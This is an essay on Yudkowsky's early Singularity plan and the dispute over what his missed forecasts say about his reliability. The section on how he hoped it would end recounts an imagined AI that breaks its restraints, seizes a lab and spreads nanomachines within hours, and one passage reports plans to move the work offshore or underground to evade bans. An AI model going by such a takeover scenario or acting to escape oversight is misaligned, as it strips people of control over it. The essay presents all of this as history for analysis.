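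| $100 million to $1 billion or more | "Definitely" reach the Singularity, perhaps before nanotechnological war |

The budget he asked for was 300 to 3,000 times smaller than the one he thought was sure to work. He called the figures guesses, including the number of zeros, and asked readers who knew more about nonprofits to correct him. One of the few real budgets he had found was the Foresight Institute's, which spent $404,000 in 1997.

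Yudkowsky hoped to release the first Flare within six months to a year, and to have an Aicore that "does something cool" two or three years after handing Flare over to somebody else. He expected that getting a substantial number of users would take at least four years in total, and admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt a little unrealistic. If the project had set off a rush into AI by the end of those four years, he thought six more should be enough to finish.

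The six years seem to come from the deadline, since a 2010 target leaves six years after the first four. Yudkowsky thought it pointless to schedule anything beyond the first versions of Flare and Aicore, and he called all his development times wild guesses. That was reasonable for a research project in 2000, but it means he never estimated how long it would take to build a mind that could improve itself, which was the hardest part.

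Yudkowsky thought a lot about who should be in charge. His nightmare was that, with the seed AI almost ready to run, the institute's directors would lose their nerve or demand unworkable safety rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Asked who should decide how to program the last AI, he answered "Well, me, of course", and then, more generally, whoever knew the most about it. He considered this an engineering question, so he didn't want the directors, a government or a worldwide vote to settle it. As a safeguard, the staff would have the right to take the code, quit together and start a new institute. This would protect the engineers from interference by the board, but the arrangement included no safeguard against the engineers' own mistakes. He accepted that they might make mistakes, but thought politics would be worse.

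He also planned for legal obstacles. If American laws became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He suggested keeping copies of the work offshore. If governments banned AI altogether, the programmers might have to go underground and contribute anonymously.

### How he hoped it would end

A few months before publishing the plan, Yudkowsky described the ending he wanted, first day by day and then hour by hour. In *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), little happens until July 2007. The Singularity Institute, which did not exist when he wrote this, then asks for the use of January's "Planetary Computing Day", a monthly event at which people donate the world's spare computing power to charity. On 6 July, it announces in a press release full of jargon that it is testing an AI. A hostile group issues its usual denunciation, and hardly anybody pays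 attention.

Yudkowsky imagined a Singularity with "No fuss. No mess. No time to panic." In his scenario, the AI starts running on 8 January 2008. At nine in the morning, US Eastern time, it gets past whatever had been holding it back and begins to rewrite itself. The only visible sign is on one screen at the institute. By ten it controls the small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement. By eleven its machines are spreading through the atmosphere, and at two in the afternoon the Singularity happens everywhere at once.

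He called this his "hoped-for timeline", so it is closer to a wish than a forecast. Bryan Moss objected the same day that the press release would surely contain the word "Singularity", because it would come from the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky conceded that this was "a darned good point". He said that keeping quiet conflicted with attracting resources, and he leaned towards attracting people who liked technology, since those who feared it could panic anyway. He concluded that honesty was probably still the best policy.

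By January 2000, Yudkowsky had dropped the idea of running the AI on everybody's computers because it gave politicians and protesters too obvious a target. His plan was for the institute to spend a couple of million dollars quietly renting the best supercomputer available for a few days. If the hardware was too slow, the team would go back to research and wait for a better machine.

### If nanotechnology came first

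Yudkowsky feared that the real deadline might be closer to 2005, which he called "damned tenuous", so he listed things to do in case the institute lost the race. The first was to make sure that some people survived, probably in space stations that could support life indefinitely and were out of the line of fire. He reasoned that as long as intelligent life remained somewhere in the solar system, someone would eventually write an AI. The institute couldn't build such stations, but it could pay for design work in advance so that others could launch them soon after nanotechnology arrived. In the short term, he thought it might fund a single paper on the subject.

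Yudkowsky considered a "brute-force" seed AI the most effective fallback. He thought nanotechnology would probably produce far more powerful computers, perhaps among its first products. The institute would therefore design a seed AI that ran too slowly on existing machines and run it as soon as the new ones appeared. The AI would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through many more possibilities.

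His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky believed that it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, and speculated that it was about a billionth as smart as him. (The usual figure for Deep Blue is 200 million positions a second.) But chess was an easy case because its rules define every legal move and determine who has won, while a program searching for a better design for its own mind has no such rules. Yudkowsky recognised that it was an open question whether brute force could reach human intelligence, but thought it was worth trying.

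If that failed too, doctors might attach tiny devices to brain cells and try to produce a person clever enough to write the AI. But this would need medical nanotechnology, which he expected to arrive after the weapons.

### A private team instead

Yudkowsky changed the plan soon after founding the institute in July 2000. In the note where he declared much of it obsolete, he wrote that the institute did not intend to develop the AI as open-source software. Instead, a private research team would design a seed AI, whose three stages would replace the long sequence of technologies in the original plan. The old strategy would remain a fallback if seed AI proved harder than expected.

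Yudkowsky was reversing one of the plan's main premises. In January he had thought a mind was too complex for any one project, but within a year or so he thought a small private team might manage it. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI and referred readers to the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI". He announced that paper in May 2000 with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived", and asked readers to tell their friends, and to have those friends tell theirs. In a notice for the Foresight Institute, he described it as a discussion of how to build a general intelligence, particularly one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. He expected to extend the paper considerably.

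A paper can be a good reason to change one's mind, but this was a weak basis for cutting the resources so sharply. To learn how much work a design will take, people usually have to build some of it. Yudkowsky's evidence that the job had become smaller was his own theory of how to do it, and he cited no working program that supported the theory. (He later argued with the economist Robin Hanson over whether a small project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, and MIRI published their 2008 debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).)

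Flare continued as a separate project after the change. The institute launched it in July 2001 under a programmer called Dmitriy Myshkin, according to KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001). In *Goals of Flare* (2001), which has a foreword entitled "Earth needs Flare", the Singularity Institute promised that programmers would use the language to solve problems they could not realistically solve in any other. Nobody had written any of Flare yet. On the project's overview page, the Singularity Institute (2001) said it hoped for a first line of code in late August, and that the AI team would probably have to begin in Python, an existing language, because Flare wouldn't be ready.

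Some programmers doubted the idea. Samantha Atkins told Yudkowsky on the mailing list that XML was a format for moving data between computers, and that she could scarcely think of "a more crippled way" to write something as sophisticated as a superintelligence. Flare's designers did intend to let programmers write in a simpler notation, resembling Python, instead of typing XML. But the language never caught on, and its page in the software directory SourceForge, *Flare Programming Language* (2001), still has no reviews.

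"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which the institute released in draft in April 2002, gives the fullest account of the AI itself. Yudkowsky was more modest this time. In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, he called the paper the institute's "shot at the problem" of a general theory of intelligence. From bottom to top, the theory's five levels are code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, in which a mind strings thoughts together to solve a problem.

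*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes intelligence as a system of specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body. Removing one part can therefore disable the whole system, as removing the heart kills a person. Yudkowsky supported this view with an argument from evolution. If an eye needed five genes, each present in a fifth of the population, only one person in 5⁵, or 3,125, would have a complete eye. Evolution therefore can't build complicated organs from genes that most people lack, so nearly everyone must share the machinery of the mind. He concluded that an AI designer should study what separates a human from an amoeba more than what makes one human cleverer than another.

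He blamed earlier failures in AI on "physics envy", the hope of finding one simple principle behind intelligence. He thought researchers had tried logic, then neural networks, then other ideas, each time leaving out most of what a mind needs. He warned AI designers to expect the task to be bigger than it looked, "even after you take this rule into account".

The paper was published in 2007 as a book chapter of more than a hundred pages (Yudkowsky 2007). Its theory was already five years old and came from the period that Yudkowsky now calls obsolete. The institute never built an AI from it.

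In "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", Yudkowsky told possible recruits to the team that the work demanded exceptional talent, which fitted his view that the main obstacle was a shortage of brilliant people. Later readers suspected that the document was at least partly out of date. His ambition outlasted his designs, and about a decade after the plan he still hoped to study mathematics, work out how a self-modifying AI should make decisions, and then write the AI and run it. According to an old version of LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry, the institute was one of several organisations pursuing a seed AI, and no seed AI was known to exist. In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the institute described itself as a leader in studying the impact of advanced AI and as a networking centre for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors.

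### What he assumed about AI

Both versions of the plan assumed that people would design an AI's mind by hand, part by part. Yudkowsky wrote that this would take more genius than any earlier breakthrough in history, not just "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He hoped to supply much of the genius himself, as "the Drexler of transhuman AI", and if he wasn't good enough, he would look as widely as possible for someone who was. He thought his existing ideas were sufficient, but he was also sure that in five years the team would look back on that and "laugh our heads off". This was an odd thing to expect, since five years later would be 2005, when he would have liked those ideas to produce a Singularity.

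Yudkowsky's one example of the kind of program he wanted was Eurisko, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It worked with rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases", could modify its own rules, and produced new results in subjects from games to the design of computer chips. Yudkowsky considered it the only attempt anyone had made at a true artificial mind. He found this comforting because it meant there was no long history of failure to explain, and the one attempt "did pretty well".

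Yudkowsky got this record by leaving out every other project, because he thought each had captured only one aspect of thought. A less sympathetic reader could count them as fifty years of failed attempts. Eurisko was also hard to check, because its source code wasn't available. By 2002 Yudkowsky acknowledged that its results were controversial and might have been "mildly exaggerated". He was surprised that hardly anyone had reused its methods, and that even Lenat hadn't used them in his next project. He thought other researchers had wrongly treated Eurisko as a failed theory rather than a useful tool. But it's also possible that the methods didn't work well enough on new problems to be worth reusing.

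AI has since advanced mostly by the route he rejected. Today's leading systems are large neural networks. Engineers write a fairly short training program, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the network as it processes enormous amounts of text and other data. Nobody programs in the concepts or the steps of reasoning, and researchers often can't explain how a finished network does what it does. The work still takes great skill, but companies also spend billions of dollars on hardware, which has contributed far more than Yudkowsky expected. In 2002 he dismissed the early claim that neural networks shared the brain's architecture, saying they were at most comparable to an earthworm's. He did grant that people could train them on any problem easy enough for the available computing power, which turned out to include a great many problems once the computers were large enough. The brute-force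 fallback was the part of the plan that came closest to giving hardware this much importance, and even that depended on a seed AI that somebody had designed.

The strategy Yudkowsky gave up in 2000 has held up better than the one that replaced it. AI did become an industry, and helping programmers write and debug code is one of its main businesses, although this happened well after 2010 and without Flare or domdules. He also predicted that people would do most ordinary programming by telling an AI what they wanted in natural language. He thought the plan didn't need that stage, and said he included it mostly in case the institute's publicists wanted to talk to *Wired*.

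## The case that the early forecasts should lower trust in him

Ben Garfinkel began reading Yudkowsky's old plans and mailing-list posts to learn how people who worry about human extinction had come by their ideas. Garfinkel researched AI governance at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The reading lowered his opinion of Yudkowsky's track record, yet he kept hearing from other people that Yudkowsky was exceptionally good at predicting and thinking about AI. He wrote some notes on the discrepancy but did nothing with them.

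Garfinkel went back to the subject after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" essay in 2022. He thought the essay was wrong and would do harm if many people believed it. It contained hardly any new argument, so he took the strong reaction to it as a sign that readers were deferring to Yudkowsky.

Some commenters on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* disagreed. One pointed out that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words on the difficulty of alignment in late 2021, so readers had plenty of arguments to assess. Another doubted that many people had read them, because they were long and badly organised and had no summaries. The same commenter added that people who have read the arguments on both sides can still defer to Yudkowsky on how to weigh them, which seems right.

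### What he concluded

Garfinkel still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and thought that AI might deserve more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He also noted that many experts besides Yudkowsky are very worried.

Garfinkel objected only to the extra weight that people give an estimate because it is Yudkowsky's. Suppose ten people have each studied AI risk for years. Nine put the chance of extinction at 5%, and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. A reader who gives Yudkowsky's estimate as much weight as the other nine combined ends up at 52%. If she weights all ten equally, as Garfinkel advises, she ends up at about 14%. That is still nearly three times the other nine's estimate, but she no longer thinks extinction is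 more likely than not.

Garfinkel mentioned this kind of averaging as a better approach to deference, though still far from the best. Some people in the pool deserve more weight than others, and the pool as a whole may be too pessimistic, because people who think the danger is small have less reason to spend years on it. One reader made a related point in a comment on Garfinkel's LessWrong post, *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, suggesting that researchers who disagree with Yudkowsky mostly don't bother to engage with him or the communities around him.

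The exact probability that AI will kill everyone can matter a lot to funders. A commenter on the original post gave the example of work to prevent pandemics that could wipe out humanity. That work only helps if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If AI has a 99.99% chance of doing so, a figure some people had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, the work keeps only a ten-thousandth of its value. At 95%, which another commenter thought was closer to his real view, it keeps a twentieth, and below 50%, it keeps more than half. A funder who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate might therefore stop funding pandemic prevention, while one who adopts Garfinkel's would hardly change anything.

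Garfinkel worried about other harms. People who expect to die soon tend to be anxious and unhappy, and a community that publicly says it expects this may look irrational or cultish and have trouble recruiting. He also thought there was a small chance that the belief would lead somebody to do something drastic and harmful.

### The steps of the argument

Garfinkel didn't number his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

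1. Between 1999 and 2001, Yudkowsky made confident and dramatic forecasts about nanotechnology and about his own team's AI, and they were wrong.
2. The nanotechnology forecast resembles what he says now. In both cases, he expects an emerging technology to kill everyone soon and is far more confident of it than other people are.
3. He had already thought hard about the subject and belonged to the community that discussed it, so this was not an offhand opinion.
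4. The way people think at twenty is a fair guide to the way they think later.
5. He has not visibly become more cautious as a result of the misses.
6. So his confidence today is not a good reason to believe him over other people who know the subject well.

The case rests mostly on the resemblance between Yudkowsky's early view of nanotechnology and his later view of AI. Garfinkel calls the resemblance striking, and describes the early view as near-term extinction "by default". The essay he quotes comes close to this. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that civilisation would keep changing until it either created superintelligence or wiped itself out, and that his best guess was that "the issue will be settled now". He was very confident about when nanotechnology would arrive, but less confident about whether anyone would survive it. He didn't give a probability for extinction in the essay, and in the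 plan he published about a year later he called it a significant chance.

Yudkowsky was wrong about the date, but his prediction about the war was never tested because the technology never came. His best-known claim today is about what smarter-than-human AI would do once built, and a bad record on arrival dates is only indirect evidence about that. The record is better evidence that he tends to be too sure, which is how Garfinkel mostly uses it.

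The third step is a reply to people who compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel thought it was very unusual for someone that age to decide that a technology would probably kill everyone within a decade, then start an organisation and spend years working on the problem. A commenter agreed that it was unusual but thought it reflected well on Yudkowsky, since it would be worse for a student to believe such a thing and do nothing. That may be a fair judgment of character, but Garfinkel only needs to show that Yudkowsky really believed the forecast, and founding an institute on it is very strong evidence that he did.

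He offers less support for the fourth step. He knows a lot of people in their early twenties and thinks their present work is likely to predict their later work, though he expects the quality to improve. But he hasn't seen their later careers yet.

Garfinkel knew that Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2003. But as Garfinkel remembered it, when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mostly explained why he had taken so long to become afraid of AI and said little about why his forecasts were wrong.

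Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky's long experience and pioneering role are good reasons to give his views more weight than most people's. His conclusion that Yudkowsky deserves no extra weight therefore depends on the misses cancelling out both advantages. He believed they did, but hardly argued for it. He later admitted that this left the post's main claim "importantly under-supported", and said he should have either defended it properly or presented the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

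### The six examples

Garfinkel gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence, and called only the first two "fairly clearcut".

| Example | How Garfinkel classed it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction as the likely result | Fairly clear-cut | Yudkowsky was about twenty |
| His own small team would build AI beyond the human level, probably by about 2010 | Fairly clear-cut | It comes from the same few years |
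| A few programmers with little computing power would set off a sudden leap in AI (2008) | Somewhat disputable | AI could still advance in a sudden leap |
| The early arguments for AI risk were close to decisive (early 2010s) | Somewhat disputable | Readers must accept Garfinkel's criticism of those arguments |
| "Coherence arguments" gave strong support to the case for AI risk (mid-2010s) | Somewhat disputable | Garfinkel later thought he might have misread Yudkowsky |
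| He has not taken his mixed record into account | Somewhat "meta" | He has disowned his work from before 2003 |

The fourth and fifth examples are about arguments, which can't come true or fail the way a dated forecast can. Yudkowsky recalled that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel stressed that Yudkowsky might still be right about the danger, but he thought this estimate was much too high for the arguments available then. Those arguments usually started from the premise that AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, and many people in the field have since moved away from that premise.

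Coherence arguments start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that if someone's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, they can be described as always picking the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the person wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Yudkowsky opened a 2016 introduction to AI risk with an argument of this kind. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that we can infer very little from the theorem about what an AI will do, because even a machine that only twitches can count as maximising utility if its utility is highest when it twitches. Garfinkel agreed with the objection. After Shah and another commenter suggested a more charitable reading of what Yudkowsky had meant, Garfinkel said that on further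 reflection he might remove the example.

For someone who doesn't accept Garfinkel's criticisms of the later arguments, the case therefore depends on the two forecasts from 1999 to 2001 and on whether Yudkowsky learned from them.

### Picking the worst predictions

Garfinkel was open about the weaknesses of his evidence. He called the examples "cherry-picked" in a heading, and wrote that a fuller survey of Yudkowsky's predictions would surely make a better impression. He mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice and said it might be unfair to bring up something so old. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him and has often warned against deferring too much. He hadn't properly read some of the technical papers, and he gave himself about a 50% chance of eventually wanting to correct something in the post.

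These admissions didn't satisfy one reader on LessWrong, who asked why Garfinkel, if he knew the examples were cherry-picked, didn't "make them not-cherry-picked." The reader thought Garfinkel was knowingly posting something misleading.

Garfinkel replied to this objection in advance, in a footnote. He agreed that it is normally bad to pick out someone's worst predictions, even with a warning, but he hoped it was fair here because many people already respected Yudkowsky very highly and Yudkowsky often drew attention to the predictions he had got right. For readers who had heard only praise, the post filled in the rest of the record. At least one newcomer to the subject thanked Garfinkel in the comments for pointing out misses they hadn't known about. But a reader who hasn't heard the praise will get a one-sidedly negative picture.

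Some invented numbers show how much the selection matters. Suppose Yudkowsky made forty forecasts that people can check. A careful forecaster gets 5% of his forecasts badly wrong, a reckless one gets 30% badly wrong, and the errors are independent. If you draw two forecasts at random and both are bad misses, the odds shift strongly towards recklessness:

0.30² / 0.05² = 0.09 / 0.0025 = 36

Suppose you search all forty forecasts for the worst ones. You will almost certainly find two bad misses if the forecaster is reckless, but you will also find two about 60% of the time if he is careful. Finding two misses this way therefore favours recklessness by only about 1.7 to 1.

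Garfinkel's evidence is better than this second case suggests if he chose the forecasts because they were important, not because they were wrong. This is close to what he first had in mind. He had the impression that "some dramatic and confident belief" about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and he wrote down the first examples that came to mind. Then he realised he couldn't show that these were the main beliefs of each period, or that he hadn't forgotten some better ones. He didn't want to spend the time on a thorough survey, so he dropped the claim and called the examples cherry-picked.

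I think he gave up too much for the first two examples.

The early forecasts were Yudkowsky's reasons for founding the institute and for the work he planned to do there, so critics who cite them aren't picking out minor remarks. Their main weakness as evidence is that they cover only one stage of his career, as a commenter pointed out when Garfinkel repeated the phrase "at each stage". They are also connected. Yudkowsky wanted AI by 2010 largely because he expected nanotechnology by then, so the two misses count for less than two unrelated ones would.

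A complete survey would best answer the objection, but someone would have to decide which remarks count as predictions and which of those came true. Such judgments can differ widely. Adam Becker reports in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*, that Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower.

### What Garfinkel stood by

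After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote a long comment on what he had got right and wrong. He admitted that he had under-argued his main claim and said he should have explained how he chose the examples. He also said he would have made his point about sudden progress more carefully. He meant that it was unreasonable in the 2000s to be very confident of a sudden leap, when nobody had yet answered several objections to the idea. He wasn't claiming that experts now agree it won't happen.

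Garfinkel still thought that Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public. He also rejected the idea that Yudkowsky's estimates must be especially reliable because he was early. He wrote that the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some are early only because they are too confident to wait for the evidence. Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to a pioneer, all else being equal.

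Several commenters had praised Yudkowsky's influence. Garfinkel agreed that it had probably been very good for the world, but he didn't think it made Yudkowsky's estimates more accurate. He imagined a case in which Yudkowsky wrote all the same things but never published them, and a freak magnetic storm put the ideas into his readers' heads instead. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his beliefs would be just as reliable. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky published the work because he knew it was important, and that he deserves credit for being right about this. He does, but recognizing which problems matter is a different skill from judging whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 99%.

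### Other critics

Later critics have mostly used Yudkowsky's record more briefly than Garfinkel did, and with fewer qualifications. In *Epistemics*, an April 2023 post on his blog Reflective Altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad wrote that Yudkowsky "has a track record of bombastic and inaccurate predictions". He added that Yudkowsky had contradicted scholarly consensus because of elementary confusions, and asked whether such a person deserves the deference he gets. The passage shows that a critic could by then mention Yudkowsky's poor record in passing. Thorstad was introducing a series of posts and said that he was only sketching its topics, so he didn't list the predictions he meant, and the passage adds no evidence to Garfinkel's.

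Becker's book puts the early singularity forecasts in a longer history. In 1962, I. J. Good wrote that a computer able to design a better computer would probably exist by 1978 and would cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 2009, Kurzweil claimed that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. Yudkowsky's dates look fairly normal for someone writing about the singularity. This is a reason to distrust the whole tradition's dates, and it makes his misses weaker evidence that he was unusually bad at forecasting. But Garfinkel was comparing him with other people who study AI risk today, rather than with earlier writers such as Good.

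A reviewer of Becker's book, who had been a guest at a Foresight gathering on nanotechnology in 2005, was harsher about the ideas themselves. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, the reviewer described the beliefs that motivate some of the world's richest men as "frankly unhinged". This is a criticism of those men's beliefs, not of Yudkowsky's forecasting.

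Critics can also find a different mistake in the same years. Transformer's *Book Review*, on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens by comparing Yudkowsky to a figure from Greek tragedy, because his warnings about AI made the technology more attractive to others. In this account, his early error was to think that AI would be safe, and the missed dates are not part of it. The reviewer found the book a chore to read but thought it should be a wake-up call.

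Unreliable versions of the old forecasts have also begun to circulate. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous web archive of failed AI predictions, has an entry on nanotechnology, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, that quotes him as giving a "greater than 70% chance" that it would arrive between 2003 and 2015 and kill everyone by default. The entry cites Garfinkel's post, but the post doesn't contain this quotation. The passage Garfinkel quotes gives a bolder date, "no later than 2010", and doesn't include the claim that nanotechnology would kill everyone by default, which is closer to Garfinkel's own summary.

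In a second entry in Boys Who Cried AI, Yudkowsky guesses in 2001 that his seed AI would be "going critical" between 2005 and 2020. Garfinkel's post has the same dates, but the wording there is that the AI would "reach transhumanity". The archive lists 2010 as the predicted arrival, although its quotation allows for any year up to 2020.

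## The case that they should count for little

Readers defended Yudkowsky against Garfinkel in two ways. Some thought the forecasts reveal little about him today because they are old and he has openly disowned them. Others agreed that he is overconfident but thought this matters far less than his originality. Someone can hold either view without the other, and the second would still apply if he had made the forecasts last year.

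### The old school essay

In a comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended Yudkowsky on the grounds of his youth. He thought criticising the nanotechnology forecast was about as sensible as digging up somebody's high-school essay to attack its stance on communism. In early high school, he wrote, he himself had believed that the American economy was going to collapse because the country was setting up a global surveillance state, that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year, and that people could easily have automated all art if a vaguely defined social movement hadn't wanted to keep it human. He called these opinions dumb but said he wasn't ashamed of them, because he had been young and trying to get his bearings.

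Critics can attack Yudkowsky's early opinions only because he published them, sometimes with surprisingly good arguments for them. Habryka was confident that he could find crazier opinions for every leading figure in effective altruism (the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers) if he could go back to what they thought in high school. This seriously weakens Garfinkel's conclusion, because he compares Yudkowsky with other people who have studied AI risk for years, and nobody knows what most of them would have predicted at twenty. Their predictions might have been worse than his.

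The comparison with a school essay is weaker. Yudkowsky was about twenty, and he soon founded an institute partly because of the forecast. Garfinkel wrote that twenty "isn't (in my view) actually all that young". Garfinkel used old examples because forecasts about new technologies can take decades to test, so recent ones rarely have a clear outcome. If readers exclude everything Yudkowsky wrote before 2003, they are left judging mostly his arguments, and people still disagree about whether those were any good.

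Habryka also pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned his writing from those years and had told visitors to his website to treat it as another person's. Another commenter replied that disavowing an opinion doesn't erase a bad prediction from your track record. Habryka answered that it still affects how much the prediction should worry people, who would trust Yudkowsky less if he had said that he was merely unlucky and would reason the same way again. Both points seem right. The bad prediction stays on his record, but it is a poorer guide to his next forecast if he has changed the reasoning behind it.

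Yudkowsky made a related defence himself, in an imaginary dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. A character mocks a "teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected a seed AI in 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015, and is shocked that the young man gave no probability distribution. Yudkowsky replies that almost nobody did that in 1999 and it is unreasonable to expect a nineteen-year-old to have already worked out later standards.

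This is only partly true. As a commenter on Garfinkel's post pointed out, the economist Robin Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996. Yudkowsky had also learned to state his uncertainty within about a year of the forecast in the dialogue. He put probabilities on his nanotechnology forecast in "The Plan to Singularity", but the range he gave was still much too narrow.

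### "Only a guess"

Habryka then went through Garfinkel's examples one at a time. The second was the 2001 estimate that the institute's own AI would arrive between 2005 and 2020. Garfinkel had quoted the dates but not the next sentence, which called the timescale "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". Habryka didn't think this was a very confident prediction. He would mark Yudkowsky down for saying the same thing today, but not for saying it more than twenty years earlier, at about the age of a college freshman.

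He read the range as something like a 70% interval rather than a 90% one. On that reading, a miss is weaker evidence of overconfidence. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% intervals miss three times in ten, and his 90% intervals miss once in ten. Suppose a badly overconfident forecaster misses six times in ten with either kind of interval. A single miss then favours overconfidence by 2 to 1 if the interval was meant as 70%, and by 6 to 1 if it was meant as 90%.

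Yudkowsky's other remarks from that year fit the 90% reading better. A 70% interval with the rest split evenly would leave a 15% chance that the AI arrived after 2020. Someone who believed that would have had little reason to be as dismissive of 2025 as Yudkowsky was in his reply to Jim Fehlinger.

Habryka also thought that predicting human-level AI by 2020 didn't sound crazy for someone writing in 2000, though he considered the date aggressive. He thought it might have happened if the field had avoided a slump, progress in computer chips had sped up instead of slowing down, and more talented people had gone into the work. But Habryka was defending a forecast about AI in general, and Yudkowsky was forecasting what his own institute would do. The chance that a tiny nonprofit would get there first in those years was much smaller than the chance that anyone would get there.

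The remark about funding helps him more, because the institute never had anything like the money he wanted. But he didn't attach a sum to the dates, so nobody can say whether the institute failed to meet his condition or met it and missed the date anyway.

Habryka still believed most of what Garfinkel criticised in the later examples. He expected AI to advance in sudden leaps and put the chance of doom above 50%. So he objected to the complaint that Yudkowsky had never acknowledged his mixed record. Yudkowsky had already said that his early views were wrong, and he still held the later ones. Habryka thought it would be dishonest for Yudkowsky to apologise for views he still held, and that Garfinkel could not call those views mistaken and also accuse Yudkowsky of hiding a change of mind. This is a good answer for the later examples, but it doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky had learned anything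 about forecasting from the early ones, which Garfinkel said was one of his main questions.

They also argued about whether the case for AI risk had depended on a sudden leap in ability, or "fast takeoff". Habryka couldn't remember anyone calling this a necessary premise. Garfinkel cited a 2016 exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan, in which Yudkowsky listed three claims that together make unfriendly AI a critical problem. One was that AIs might gain ability very rapidly. Garfinkel added that MIRI's best-developed papers had titles such as "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics".

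Habryka then agreed that a takeoff lasting between a week and ten years was a core premise. He said that a year would leave people with a few more options than a week but wouldn't change the basic argument. A range that wide makes the premise much easier to defend, but, as Habryka acknowledged, Yudkowsky expected something closer to a week. Garfinkel was mainly criticising how sure Yudkowsky had been of that.

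### Gwern's objections

In *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a LessWrong post linking to his essay, Garfinkel told readers that Gwern Branwen had left a "useful critical comment" on the original. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for long, heavily researched essays, had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, when both were on the SL4 mailing list, so he remembered much of this history at first hand. He agreed with some of Garfinkel's criticisms. He had found the idea behind the Flare programming language ludicrous at the time, but he thought almost no effort had gone into it and that critics had since made far too much of it.

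Gwern disagreed with Garfinkel about Yudkowsky's technical work, including "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". Garfinkel suspected that this work had held up badly, partly because it looks nothing like deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI. According to Gwern, Yudkowsky had said that such methods would be extremely dangerous if they worked and very hard to make safe, and had never said that they couldn't work. Gwern thought the warning still held in 2022, because researchers had no decent way to give an AI human values without fixing them in a form that nobody could correct later.

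Garfinkel replied that he had a different reason for thinking the work had failed. Yudkowsky had expected a successor to that theory to let a very small group build a general AI, but as far as Garfinkel could tell, nobody had built anything significant on it in about fifteen years. Gwern's defence concerns whether Yudkowsky was right about the danger, but the theory could be useless for building an AI even if he was.

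Gwern also thought deep learning had turned out much as Yudkowsky expected. In his account, very simple programs, a few dozen lines long, had taken over one field after another, and small differences between them produced large differences in ability. This resembles parts of Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate with Hanson, but not the hand-designed mind of "The Plan to Singularity". Even in 2008 Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement, while the simple programs that succeeded needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel didn't think Hanson had done well in the debate either. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel called a clear dead end. But Garfinkel thought Hanson was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky about the importance of computing power and data.

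Garfinkel had pointed out that most researchers now gave less weight to Yudkowsky's particular disaster scenario than they did when they entered the field. Gwern's broadest objection was that it was perverse to count this small retreat from Yudkowsky's position against him without counting the much larger movement towards it. He replied that there would hardly have been a field to enter without Yudkowsky, who had been almost alone in taking the problem seriously in the 1990s. By 2022 a dozen organisations were working on it. The researchers might also have moved some of their worry to other disasters, such as many competing AIs going wrong together, without becoming less worried overall.

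Garfinkel agreed that this movement was to Yudkowsky's credit, but he doubted that it made Yudkowsky's probabilities better than those of the people who had moved. He imagined someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their own estimates, but not to anywhere near 50%. The forecaster would have seen something that others missed, but would probably still have been overconfident. If a reasonable estimate had risen from 1% to 5%, for example, the 50% forecast would have been ten times too high.

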